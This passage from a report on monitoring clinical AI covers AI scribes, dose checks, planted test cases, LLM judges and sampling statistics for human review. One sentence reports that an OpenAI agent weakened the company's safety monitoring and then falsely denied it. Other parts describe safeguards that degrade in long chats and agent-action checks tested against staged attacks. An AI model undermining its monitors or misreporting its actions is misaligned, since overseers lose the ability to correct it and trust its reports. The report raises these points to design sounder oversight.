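Riverside is also the only site with version 4.3 of the scribe, so the table cannot show whether the clinic or the new version is causing the problem. Staff can find out by running version 4.3 on a test computer at the main hospital. If the dose check does not run there either, the vendor's update is probably the cause, and coverage would fall to zero everywhere once the other sites installed it.

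Riverside's drafts went through despite the hospital's rule on holding them. If the engineers had built the hold into the dose check, version 4.3 would not have triggered it, because that version never called the dose check. A separate program should hold the drafts. It could start a timer when each draft appears and hold the draft if no dose check result arrives within, say, a minute. Riverside produces about 36 notes a day, so the program would have raised an alarm at the first missing result, on the first morning.

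Staff should match results to notes by ID, because totals can hide missed checks. If the dose check had run twice on 800 of the main hospital's notes, there would have been 20,000 results for 20,000 notes, even though 800 notes had not been checked.

The two counts should also come from sources that the AI tool does not control. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, so an AI system's own account of its controls is not enough evidence. The program that compares the counts can fail too. If it sends the control's owner a short message every day, even when nothing is wrong, a missing message alerts the owner that the program may have failed.

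Coverage would probably not have revealed the two silent failures in Boston. The software may well have kept evaluating both rules and finding that no alert was due, which would count as a completed check. Hospitals therefore also need to track how often each control raises a flag. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes earlier research in which six statistical methods for finding unusual changes in alert counts all detected known malfunctions in four systems. This result does not show how many unknown malfunctions the methods would miss or how many false warnings they would raise.

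Counts can also help establish the cause of a fault. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes infusion pumps that were supposed to receive their settings automatically from electronic orders. When staff reported that this had stopped working, initial questions about recent software upgrades did not identify the cause. Pump data then showed 80 to 90 failures in the previous two months and over 900 in the first two weeks of the current month. The team looked again and found that the upgrades were the cause.

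However, a sudden change does not always mean that software has failed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. In April 2023, staff overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply, mostly at one location. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to it. Interviews pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19, which had changed the precautions staff took.

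### Planted test cases

Flag counts are less useful at small sites. If the dose check flags 1% of notes, Riverside would have no flags on about 70% of days even with a working check. A planted test case is a faster way to tell whether the check is running. Staff send an invented interaction with a known error through the same live path as a real one.

For example, the hospital could create a fictitious patient with a penicillin allergy and play the scribe a recording in which the doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The check should flag the drug, and the flag should appear on the doctor's screen. Staff should also play a recording with a safe drug and confirm that the check does not flag it, because a check that flags every drug would pass the first test. The first test can also fail because the scribe transcribes the drug name incorrectly, so staff should also send a prepared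 draft directly to the dose check.

Staff need to mark test patients clearly in the record system so that nobody treats them, bills them or includes them in the monthly counts. Staff also need to keep the mark out of any data the dose check reads, because the check might otherwise handle test patients differently from real ones.

Wright and colleagues recommend testing alerts, including those nobody meant to change, in the live environment after any related change and after major upgrades. They also recommend that someone other than the alert's builder do the testing. The lead alert shows why both recommendations matter, because an engineer who meant to edit another rule would have tested that rule and found nothing wrong.

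Tests that use only old test patients can miss a fault. A test patient who had been on amiodarone since before November 2009 would have had the drug's old code, so the alert would have kept firing for that patient. The hospital should therefore create some new test patients after each change to its drug codes or software.

The hospital still needs counting even if it uses planted cases. If it sent one every hour, the chance that one fell within a twenty-minute outage like Tuesday's would be only one in three. Matching results to notes would reveal every draft the outage affected.

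### Controls that run but miss errors

A dose check can run on every note and still miss many serious errors. Suppose 40 of the month's 100 serious errors involve a wrong drug or dose, and the dose check flags 30 of them. Its coverage is 100%, but its miss rate is 25%, and ten dangerous drafts reach doctors marked as passed.

Planted cases can help measure the miss rate if the hospital uses enough of them. Even if the check catches all 100 planted errors, its true miss rate could be 3%, since a check with that miss rate would catch all 100 about 5% of the time. The result also applies only to the kinds of error that staff thought to plant. To find other kinds, people have to review real notes that the check passed.

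Language-model safeguards can run and still fail. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were sometimes less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI also reported that harmful content sometimes got through because a classifier, the software that rates how dangerous a text is, had underestimated its severity. These reports are credible because OpenAI was admitting faults in its own product, but it gave no failure rates.

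In May 2026, OpenAI reported progress with safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In the company's own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These figures do not show how often the safeguard still fails, so a hospital with a patient-facing chatbot should test the same crisis message at different points in a conversation, such as the second message and the eightieth.

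Updates can weaken safeguards too, but outsiders have little data on how often this happens. The hospital can collect its own evidence by repeating the same planted cases after every known update, and on a fixed schedule in case there are others it does not know about.

### Two designs that record control decisions

Xu and colleagues propose the Clinical Harness, a layer of software between AI tools and patient care. Each tool must be registered with its intended use, limits and known failures before it can run. If a CT scan falls outside the range on which a screening tool was validated, the harness blocks the tool and records the event. It also logs the versions of the tools and rules, the clinician's response and later outcomes. If clinicians repeatedly override a tool, the harness can restrict or suspend it.

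Xu and colleagues illustrate the design with nine tools for osteoporosis, but they present it as a specification and report no tests. They plan to run the harness silently at first, without affecting care, and record which controls would have fired and whether the log was complete.

ClinGuard, which checks actions that an AI agent proposes, has at least had a bench test. It puts each action through five groups of checks:

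1. Does the agent have permission to take this action and see this information?
2. Does every claim have a source?
3. Does the action follow the hospital's policies?
4. Is the action complete and consistent?
5. How risky is it, and who is responsible for it?

ClinGuard then approves the action, returns it for revision, blocks it or escalates it to a human. It bases the decision on a fixed copy of the patient's data, so a reviewer can later see what information was available at the time. It also treats an unusually high approval rate as a warning, because a check that never rejects anything may have stopped working.

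Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard by planting five kinds of fault in proposed actions, such as an invented policy number or an unfinished task reported as complete. They counted a fault as caught only if the right check fired on the faulty version and not on the original. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 in proposals based on real patients' records.

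Most of the failures in the synthetic set came from removing a required document. ClinGuard caught only 56.5% of these removals by the strict definition. The originals already lacked a required document, so the check often fired on both versions. Even so, removing another document changed ClinGuard's response from a request for revision to a block in 95% of cases.

Wu and colleagues derived the test's faults from ClinGuard's own rules, so the results show that the checks work as designed but not how many naturally occurring errors they would catch. ClinGuard also approved none of the actions in the test, partly because the data lacked required forms and insurance records. The test therefore cannot show whether ClinGuard would approve sound actions in a working hospital.

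Wu and colleagues discuss an earlier system with a similar gap. It stopped all 162 staged attacks on AI agents, but its developers did not test it on harmless messages, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

ClinGuard has not yet run in live care. Wu and colleagues propose a randomised trial at Duke Health in which hospital units would adopt it one after another. Each unit would start in a silent mode, and clinicians would label naturally occurring faults to give the first estimate of how many real errors ClinGuard misses. After that, a human would have to approve every action that affects anyone outside the system.

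## Checking individual outputs automatically

An automated checker is software, often another AI model, that judges a single output and flags it if it looks wrong or uncertain. A dose check compares each drug with a fixed list of limits, but no such list exists for a whole visit note. Since the checker doesn't have the right answer, it needs something else to judge the output by, such as the transcript, the patient record, further attempts by the same model, the answers of other models, or the reactions of earlier users.

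### Comparison with the transcript or record

The most direct check is whether a source supports each statement in the output. Software splits the output into claims, such as "takes amlodipine" or "no known allergies", finds the relevant passages in the source, and asks a language model whether they support each claim. This can work well. In a benchmark by Chung and colleagues, cited in Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes, a checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays.

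The result depends on which source the checker compares the note with. The word "amlodipine" appears in the transcript of last Tuesday's visit because the daughter mentioned her father's drug, so a checker that only looks for the drug's name there would pass the note. A comparison with the patient's own medication list would flag it, but would also flag every drug that a doctor had just prescribed for the first time. The source can also be wrong. If the speech recognition transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the wrong dose appears in both the transcript and the note, and the checker misses the error.

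Omissions are much harder to detect than added or altered facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight simple designs for a judge, a language model that reads the transcript and the note and grades the note. They used 500 pairs of notes, each a sound note and a copy with one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They measured how often the judges scored the flawed copy below the sound one, counting ties as half, so chance would give 50%. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions.

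A hospital has only one version of each note, which makes the task harder still. Two of the designs flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the sound ones. The other six flagged few notes of either kind.

The likely reason is that an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. Detection improved when the software first listed the important facts in the transcript, about 38 per consultation, and then checked the note for each one. A rule that flagged any note lacking a critical fact caught 24.6% of all notes with an omission and 39.7% of those with a critical omission, with false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. A single long prompt with similar instructions caught 36.9% and 58.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. However, each flag from the fact-by-fact method names the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, while the single prompt returns only a score. When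 a fact was missing from one section but mentioned in another, the single prompt caught 7% of cases and the fact-by-fact rule caught none.

Fox and colleagues included their own company's judge in the test, and it was barely better than chance at detecting omissions, so the negative result does not favor their company. This weakness matters because three earlier audits of AI-written notes found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. The share was only 23% in Fox and colleagues' audit, which used a stricter standard for counting an error.

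### Agreement among repeated runs

Software can also ask a model the same question several times and flag cases where the answers differ. The sepsis-reporting system at UC San Diego Health already repeats its questions. In the 3,766 model calls that Noori and colleagues logged there, pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. A single differing answer lowers this measure sharply. If five runs give four "yes" answers and one "no", 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, so agreement is 60% even though the majority is clear.

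Every run gave the same answer for 83.6% of patient-question pairs, so if the hospital sent every split vote to a person, it would send about one in six pairs. Agreement was lower on questions that require judgement, such as identifying infection (86.4%), so split votes are most common where a person's judgement is most useful.

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, so they can reveal random errors but not errors that the model repeats on every run. If a model has a 10% chance of error on each run and the errors are independent, a majority of five runs will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the model misreads the notes of 10% of patients in the same way every time, all five runs will agree on the wrong answer for those patients.

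The method suits short answers better than visit notes, because two good drafts of a note will use different words. The invented hospital could have the scribe write three drafts from the same transcript, then compare only the drugs and doses. If only one draft listed amlodipine, that would be a reason to check it. But if the transcript made it unclear whose drug it was, all three drafts might list it.

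### Agreement with other models

Other models may make different mistakes, so comparing their outputs can reveal errors that rerunning the same model would miss. Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM) uses this idea to check software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), Fang, Johnston and colleagues trained five submodels of different designs to do the same task, using 18,370 scans from a public dataset. After the product reports whether there is a bleed, the submodels analyze the same scan, and EMM counts how many agree with the product. EMM does not need access to the product's inner workings, so a hospital could use it even if the vendor did not share them.

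Fang and colleagues tested EMM on 2,919 scans, 1,315 of which showed a bleed, alongside a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration:

| Product's answer | All five submodels agreed | At least one disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,479 | 848 | 2,327 |
| Wrong | 138 | 454 | 592 |
| Total | 1,617 | 1,302 | 2,919 |

The product was wrong on 35% of the scans where at least one submodel disagreed, compared with 9% of the scans where all five agreed. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign. But in 138 cases, 23% of the product's errors, all five submodels backed the wrong answer. Of these, 117 were missed bleeds. (The paper lists them as "negative", which must refer to the product's answer, because otherwise the number of bleeds would not add up to 1,315.)

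Several models can make the same mistake because the same cases are hard for all of them. The product missed 532 bleeds. If each submodel had independently missed half of those, all five would have missed only about 17, far fewer than the 117 they actually missed. Most of the shared errors involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. Shared training data could also have contributed, but the team could not find out whether the product's developers had used the same public dataset. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous errors could give clinicians false confidence. A radiologist who sees six models report no bleed may look less carefully than one who sees no AI result.

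With advice from radiologists, the team set EMM to warn about a reported bleed only if at most two submodels agreed with the product, and about a report of no bleed only if none did. Where 5% of scans showed a bleed, warnings about reported bleeds improved the product's accuracy on those scans by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms on only 0.14%. For reports of no bleed, the product was already right about 98% of the time, so warnings improved accuracy by just 0.41%, with false alarms on 1.4%. Where 30% of scans showed a bleed, warnings about reports of no bleed improved accuracy by 3.4%, with false alarms on 1.1%. These gains assume that a radiologist who gets a warning always reaches the right answer, which the study did not test.

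A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that EMM's performance differed by gender, age and race. A hospital would also need labelled scans to train a new set of submodels for each clinical task.

### A second language model as judge

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend that an AI judge grading free text against a rubric come from a different model family than the model it grades, and warn that judges can favour long answers and their own output. A model can still catch some of its own mistakes. In *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026), five models critiqued and revised their own answers to questions about discharge summaries, and accuracy improved significantly for three of them.

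The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. In the invented hospital, a judge that passed every note would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.5% of the time and find no serious errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that passes everything scores 0.

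*MedCaseAgent* (2026) describes a system for writing case reports on rare diseases. Clinicians and a judge agreed about hallucinations in all 30 paired assessments, but only because both had passed every report, so this doesn't show whether the judge would notice a hallucination. They agreed on factuality in 23 of the 30 assessments.

Correlation has a different weakness because it doesn't detect consistent leniency. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 between physicians' and a judge's scores for AI-written intake notes in one dataset. But if a judge gave every note two points more than the physicians did, its scores would correlate perfectly with theirs, and it would still pass notes that they would fail. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), language-model judges were more lenient than clinicians in assessing whether 50 AI responses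 expressed appropriate uncertainty. That paper also notes that four judges could agree with each other and all be wrong.

Agreement also depends on what the judge has to assess. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges into a jury helped little. Judges tend to do better on narrow tasks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used them for tasks such as extracting the final diagnosis from an answer. The judges reached at least 95% precision (PPV) and 96% recall (sensitivity) when measured against one clinician. A hospital will probably learn more by having a judge check whether the transcript supports each drug in a note than by having it assess whether the note is good.

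The wording of the instruction can matter more than the choice of model. In their scribe audit, Fox and colleagues told two models to reject any suspected error that they could defensibly explain away, and the models confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors. With a more lenient instruction, they confirmed 79.0%. In a blinded check, a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors confirmed under the strict instruction. But the physician also judged nine rejected errors to be genuine, all chosen from those the models had rated important. A checker whose flags are nearly always right may therefore still reject many real errors.

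Clinicians are an imperfect standard too. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more. When three medical students labelled 100 answers for *Med-HEAL*, their kappa was only 0.287, mainly because one was stricter than the others. A judge that disagrees with a single clinician may be right, so a hospital needs several clinicians to assess the judge.

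### Predicting which answers users will reject

Some warning signs are available before the model answers. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a chat tool inside the patient-record system of an academic medical centre. Users rated only 1,196 of the 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026 with a thumbs up or thumbs down. After the team removed follow-up questions, incomplete entries and test queries, 878 rated queries remained.

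They trained a simple statistical model to predict a thumbs down from the text of the query, the user's profession and department, and the language model that would answer. They then tested it on the next 19 weeks of queries, retraining it each week. Its AUROC was 0.719, compared with 0.618 for a version that used only the text. The test set contained 168 rejected answers and 259 accepted ones, and the results depended heavily on the threshold:

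| Threshold | Queries flagged | Rejections caught | Rejections missed | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 22 | 146 | 88% |
| Medium | 263 | 138 | 30 | 52% |
| Low | 415 | 167 | 1 | 40% |

At the low threshold, the model flagged 97% of all queries, so it barely narrowed the search. At the high threshold, it was precise but missed most rejections.

The model predicts whether users will be dissatisfied with an answer, not whether the answer is wrong. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians may have been asking harder questions or expecting more detail, and the nurse practitioners may have accepted some wrong answers. The model also makes its prediction before the answer exists, so it cannot show whether a particular answer is wrong. It is better used to decide which queries should get a more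 resource-intensive check.

Users rejected the answers to 39% of the rated test queries, but rejections may be much rarer among unrated queries, because people who rate an answer often have strong feelings about it. If users would reject only 5% of all answers, the share of flags that are correct at the medium threshold would fall from 52% to about 8%.

### Why most flags are false

The same problem affects any search for rare errors. Suppose the invented hospital buys a checker with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Each month, it flags 80 of the 100 notes with serious errors and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 19,900 notes, or 995. Staff therefore get 1,075 flags, and only 80 (7.4%) are right. Reviewing them at five minutes a flag takes about 90 hours a month.

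The checker is still useful, because 1,075 notes chosen at random would contain only about five serious errors. A note that it passes also has only about a 1 in 950 chance of a serious error, compared with 1 in 200 for the average note.

Most checkers produce a score, and the hospital chooses the score at which a note gets a flag. The table shows three possible settings for the invented hospital's checker:

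| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags a month | Flags that are right | Errors missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 99% | 249 | 50 (20%) | 50 | 21 hours |
| Middle | 80% | 95% | 1,075 | 80 (7.4%) | 20 | 90 hours |
| Loose | 95% | 80% | 4,075 | 95 (2.3%) | 5 | 340 hours |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one catches 30 more errors, with about 2.3 hours of extra review for each. The loose setting catches another 15, but each of those takes nearly 17 more hours. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on the harm those errors would cause and on what else the reviewers could do with the time.

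Even the middle setting is optimistic for omissions. If all 100 serious errors were critical omissions, the fact-by-fact method that Fox and colleagues tested would catch about 40 of them and raise about 540 false alarms. The single prompt would catch about 59 and raise about 1,230. Running that prompt would cost only $920 a month at the measured price of $0.046 a note, so most of the expense would be the 108 hours of staff time needed to review its flags.

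### Ranking notes instead of blocking them

If the invented hospital blocked every draft flagged at the middle setting, it would block about 49 drafts each working day, of which 45 would have no serious error. Doctors would soon learn that blocked drafts were usually fine, and might release them without reading them.

Ranking the notes by suspicion makes better use of the same scores. Reviewers start with the most suspicious notes and stop when they run out of time. With 21 hours a month, they could review the top 249 notes and find about 50 serious errors, while 249 notes chosen at random would contain about one. With ranking, a false alarm takes five minutes of a reviewer's time without delaying anyone's care.

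The ranking can also account for where errors are common. In the invented hospital, 40 of the 400 notes from interpreter visits contain serious errors. If the checker works equally well on all notes, it raises 50 flags for interpreter visits, and 32 of them (64%) are correct. For all other visits, only 48 of 1,025 flags (4.7%) are correct. Reviewers should therefore start with the flagged interpreter visits. Knowing where errors are common also helps to break ties, which can be common with language-model judges. When Fox and colleagues asked one judge to score 198 notes from 0 to 10, it used only four different values.

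With ranking, a doctor may sign a note before a reviewer reaches it, so some errors will enter the chart and need correcting later. Blocking is better when the evidence is close to certain and the output can wait. A missing dose-check result and a new prescription for a drug listed as an allergy in the patient's record both meet these conditions. For less certain flags, the scribe could highlight the doubtful sentence and show the matching line of the transcript so the doctor can check it before signing.

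### Validating the checker locally

A threshold that works in a published test may fail in a particular hospital. Fox and colleagues' single prompt gave a perfect 10 to at least 90% of the sound notes in their benchmark, so they flagged any note that scored lower. On real notes from commercial scribes, it gave a 10 to only 55.8% of those in which their earlier audit had found no error. Under the same rule, the invented hospital would get nearly 9,000 flags a month. Fox and colleagues had to reset the threshold on the real notes to make the prompt useful again.

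The hospital therefore needs its own test set, but a random sample of notes contains too few serious errors to measure the checker's sensitivity. Staff can add errors from past incidents and insert others into accurate notes, covering each important type, such as wrong drugs, invented examinations and missing allergies. Clinicians should label the notes without seeing the checker's results, and at least two should label each note so that the hospital can measure how often they disagree.

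Planting an omission in a note takes care because the same fact often appears in more than one place. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The test set should use the transcript as its standard, or the recording if the transcript is in doubt, because doctors' notes are not reliable enough. In two public collections of consultations, all 98 of the clinicians' notes that the team examined differed from their transcripts in at least one important way.

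Suppose the checker catches 80 of 100 test errors and wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 error-free notes. Its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, and its false alarm rate from 3.8% to 6.5% (95% confidence intervals). Over a full month of notes, that would produce about 760 to 1,300 false alarms, so the hospital should wait for a few weeks of live flags before setting reviewers' hours. It should also report sensitivity separately for each kind of error, because a good result on invented drugs can hide a poor one on missing allergies.

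A change to either model can make these results out of date. If the checker changes, staff can rerun it on the same test set and compare the scores. If the scribe changes, staff need to collect and label new drafts, because the old test set contains the old version's notes and errors. The two models may change together if they depend on the same company's language model, which is another reason to choose a checker from a different family.

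The number of flags is a poor indicator of whether the checker has got worse. If it stopped catching real errors but kept raising as many false alarms, the monthly number of flags would fall only from 1,075 to 995, which could pass for ordinary variation. To notice the failure, the hospital has to keep testing the checker on notes with known errors, confirm that it ran on every live note, and have people review some of the notes it passed.

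## Sampling interactions for human review and tracking trends

People have to read some of the scribe's notes, including some that the checker passed, because the hospital measures both systems against their judgement. They can read only a small fraction, so what the hospital learns depends on how many notes they read and how the hospital picks them.

### How many notes to read

A randomly chosen note at the invented hospital has a 99.5% chance of containing no serious error. The chance that 100 random notes contain no serious error is 0.995^100, or 61%, so a reviewer who reads 100 notes and finds none has learned little. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error, reviewers have to read about 600 notes, which takes 100 hours at ten minutes each.

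If *n* randomly chosen notes contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), an approximation called the rule of three. After 300 notes with no serious errors, the rate could still be about 1%, or 200 seriously wrong notes a month if the system writes 20,000.

Much smaller samples are enough to find an error where errors are common. In interpreter visits, where 10% of notes are wrong, reviewing 29 notes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This is enough to show that a problem exists, but too few notes to estimate the error rate precisely. If 3 of the 29 notes are wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

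The hospital plans extra review of the scribe when its estimated error rate exceeds 1%, which means three or more errors in a monthly sample of 200 notes. If the true rate doubled to 1%, the sample would reach that threshold in only 32% of months. Reviewers would have to read around 1,800 notes to have about an 80% chance of detecting the doubling within one month, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

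These calculations work only for random samples. Suppose reviewers read 200 of a month's 20,000 notes and find a serious error in one. This proves only that between 1 and 19,801 of the month's notes contain a serious error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI outputs, distinguishes such strict bounds from the much narrower range that random sampling supports. If doctors choose which notes to send in, the hospital has only the strict bounds.

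### Choosing which notes to read

A simple random sample can reveal problems nobody has thought of, but it contains few notes from small groups. A stratified sample divides the notes into groups and draws at random within each. Suppose reviewers read 100 notes from interpreter visits and find 10 errors, then read 400 other notes and find 1. The raw rate of 11 in 500, or 2.2%, is far too high as an estimate of the overall error rate because interpreter visits make up a fifth of the sample but only 2% of all visits.

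Weighting corrects this. Each sampled interpreter note stands for 4 notes (400 ÷ 100), and each of the others stands for 49 (19,600 ÷ 400). The estimate is therefore 10 × 4 + 1 × 49 = 89 errors, or 0.45%. This estimate is fragile because each error found among the 400 other notes adds 49 to the total. With no errors in that group, the estimated rate would have been 0.2%, and with two it would have been 0.69%.

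A hospital can use almost any information to form the groups, even an AI system's unreliable stated confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* explains that poorly calibrated confidence still helps if it separates outputs with different error rates, because the estimate's validity comes from random sampling within each group.

Reviewing only the notes that the checker flags finds most of the errors, but it does not give the error rate for all notes. At the middle setting, 7.4% of flagged notes are seriously wrong, almost 15 times the true rate for all notes. Dividing the 80 flagged errors by all 20,000 notes gives 0.4%, which is too low because it leaves out the 20 errors that the checker missed. Reading more flagged notes would not correct either figure. Reviewing only flagged notes can also distort the trend. If the checker got worse and caught only 40 of the 100 errors,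 the scribe would appear to have improved even though it made the same number of errors.

Reviewers can remedy this by also reading some of the passed notes and weighting the results. If they read 100 flagged notes and 200 passed ones, the estimated rate is about as precise, on average, as one from 740 random notes. However, the 200 passed notes will usually contain no errors. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 280 missed errors a month, so this design can't rule out a badly failing checker.

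*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used this kind of split for part of its sample. The team chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000 for expert review. Among patients with no warning from standard prescribing-safety indicators, they randomly selected 50 whom a language model had flagged for intervention and 50 whom it had not. This gave clinicians enough of both kinds to review, but estimating a rate for all patients without a warning would require weighting each group by its share of those patients.

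The hospital should review an extra sample of notes as soon as the scribe is updated. If the update made 5% of notes seriously wrong, about 60 random notes from the first day would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. A sample that small would probably miss a rise in the rate of serious errors from 0.5% to 1%. For the tests that the hospital repeats after each update, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide from outside medicine, recommends a default of 100 fixed items, including both clear and borderline cases. Researchers should never alter the set, because they could then not tell whether a change in results came from the model or the test.

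### Combining many automated verdicts with a few human ones

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having an AI judge rate every output and clinicians rate a random sample, then using the clinicians' ratings to correct the judge's total. By contrast, teams often compare the judge with clinicians once and, if the two agree well enough, discard the clinicians' ratings and rely on the judge.

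*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple version of the correction, called prediction-powered inference:

estimated error rate = share of all notes flagged − (share of reviewed notes flagged − share of reviewed notes that are wrong)

In the invented hospital, the checker flags 5.4% of all notes. Suppose clinicians read 1,000 random notes and find that 5 are wrong, while the checker flagged 54 of the same 1,000. The checker overstates the error rate in this sample by 4.9 percentage points, and subtracting that from 5.4% gives a corrected estimate of about 0.5%. This method is right on average, however inaccurate the checker is, because the hospital knows each note's chance of being in the sample.

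But with a checker this noisy, the correction makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 if the hospital used only the clinicians' 1,000 verdicts. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a later version of the method that avoids this problem by giving less weight to an unhelpful checker.

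The number of human reviews that automated ratings can replace depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.7, and 65 human reviews combined with 2,000 automated ratings are as informative as 200 human reviews alone. Even with unlimited automated ratings, at least 60 human reviews would still be needed, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7). The invented checker's R² is about 0.055, so it could reduce 200 reviews to 189 at best. Its flags are much more useful for choosing which notes people should read.

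R² can also differ between parts of the task. Kim cites a study in which agreement between experts and language models on 21 aspects of empathic communication ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 on a version of kappa. Clinicians' reviews are most useful where the judge predicts their ratings poorly. In another of Kim's examples, 94 well-allocated reviews give the same precision as 195 badly allocated ones. However, a hospital needs a pilot to estimate R² before it can allocate reviews this way.

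### The cost of expert review: Hyperscribe

Hyperscribe, an AI scribe built into the patient-record system of the American company Canvas Medical, turns a conversation into structured chart entries, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on the cost of evaluating it. Four of the authors work for Canvas, which paid for the clinicians' time, so this is not an independent test.

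Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, of which 736 came from real visits by 168 patients and 87 were synthetic. Each rubric lists what a good note for that case should contain, with each item weighted by clinical importance. To write one, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five draft notes, and picked the best and the worst. A language model then scored each of those two drafts against the rubric three times. The team accepted the rubric only if the best draft's lowest score was above the worst draft's highest. The final set had two rubrics per case, or 1,646 in all.

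The work took 919 clinician hours over five months. The paper reports an average of 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, based on 3,108 accepted rubrics. The final set contains only 1,646, which raises the average to about 34 minutes. In 919 hours, reviewers at the invented hospital could read about 5,500 live notes, more than two years of monthly samples. The team can reuse rubrics, though. Testing a new version on all 823 cases costs about $3,600 in computing and takes no more clinician time.

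The team compared seven versions this way, and the median score rose from 84% to about 95%. Most of the gain came from switching to newer underlying models. The scores come from controlled experiments on stored cases, not from notes in live use, so they can't give an error rate for live care. Only about half of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians wrote passed the acceptance test, which favours rubrics that the scoring model can apply easily. Clinicians found treatment plans especially hard to put into rubrics, so the scores may be least informative about errors in those plans, which can be among the most dangerous.

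The evidence from live use consists of 107 comments that clinicians sent between September and December 2025. In 42, clinicians reported missing or inadequate chart entries, such as a one-sentence treatment plan. Eight were about mixed-up speakers. One clinician reported that Hyperscribe had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as her own, the same kind of mistake as the amlodipine in the invented hospital. The team traced these errors to vague instructions in one prompt. After they rewrote it and changed the speech-recognition provider, clinicians sent only two more such comments.

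Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December. This suggests that the fixes helped, but these percentages are not error rates, because the clinicians were early adopters who chose when to comment, and good notes usually prompt no comment. The comments also revealed problems that no rubric could, such as a recording that users could not stop while it was paused.

### When reviewers disagree

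The Hyperscribe team's companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), ranked ten notes per case using each clinician's rubric and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the later experiments, tau between two clinicians' rubrics was 0.38 to 0.43, which means the two rubrics put roughly 70% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

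Rubrics written by a language model agreed with clinicians' rubrics slightly better than clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (0.42 to 0.46), and they cost about 2 cents each instead of $29.50. This is weaker support for automation than it seems, because clinicians agreed more with each other than with the model in the first four experiments. The gap closed partly because the model's rubrics improved, but also because most notes now scored near the maximum, which left little difference to rank.

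Disagreement is common in other reviews too. In a clinical audit for *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), 50 cases had two reviews, and in 38 of them the reviews differed on at least one judgement. Each review involved several judgements, so agreement on any single one was higher.

When serious errors are rare, even a few reviewer mistakes can distort the estimated error rate. If reviewers wrongly call 1 sound note in 200 seriously wrong, the hypothetical hospital's estimate doubles from 0.5% to about 1%. A second clinician should therefore check every note the first calls wrong, which adds little work because there are so few. The second clinician should also read a random sample of the notes the first passed, to find errors the first missed. A written definition of "serious", with examples, helps reviewers apply the same standard from month to month.

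### Control charts and running totals

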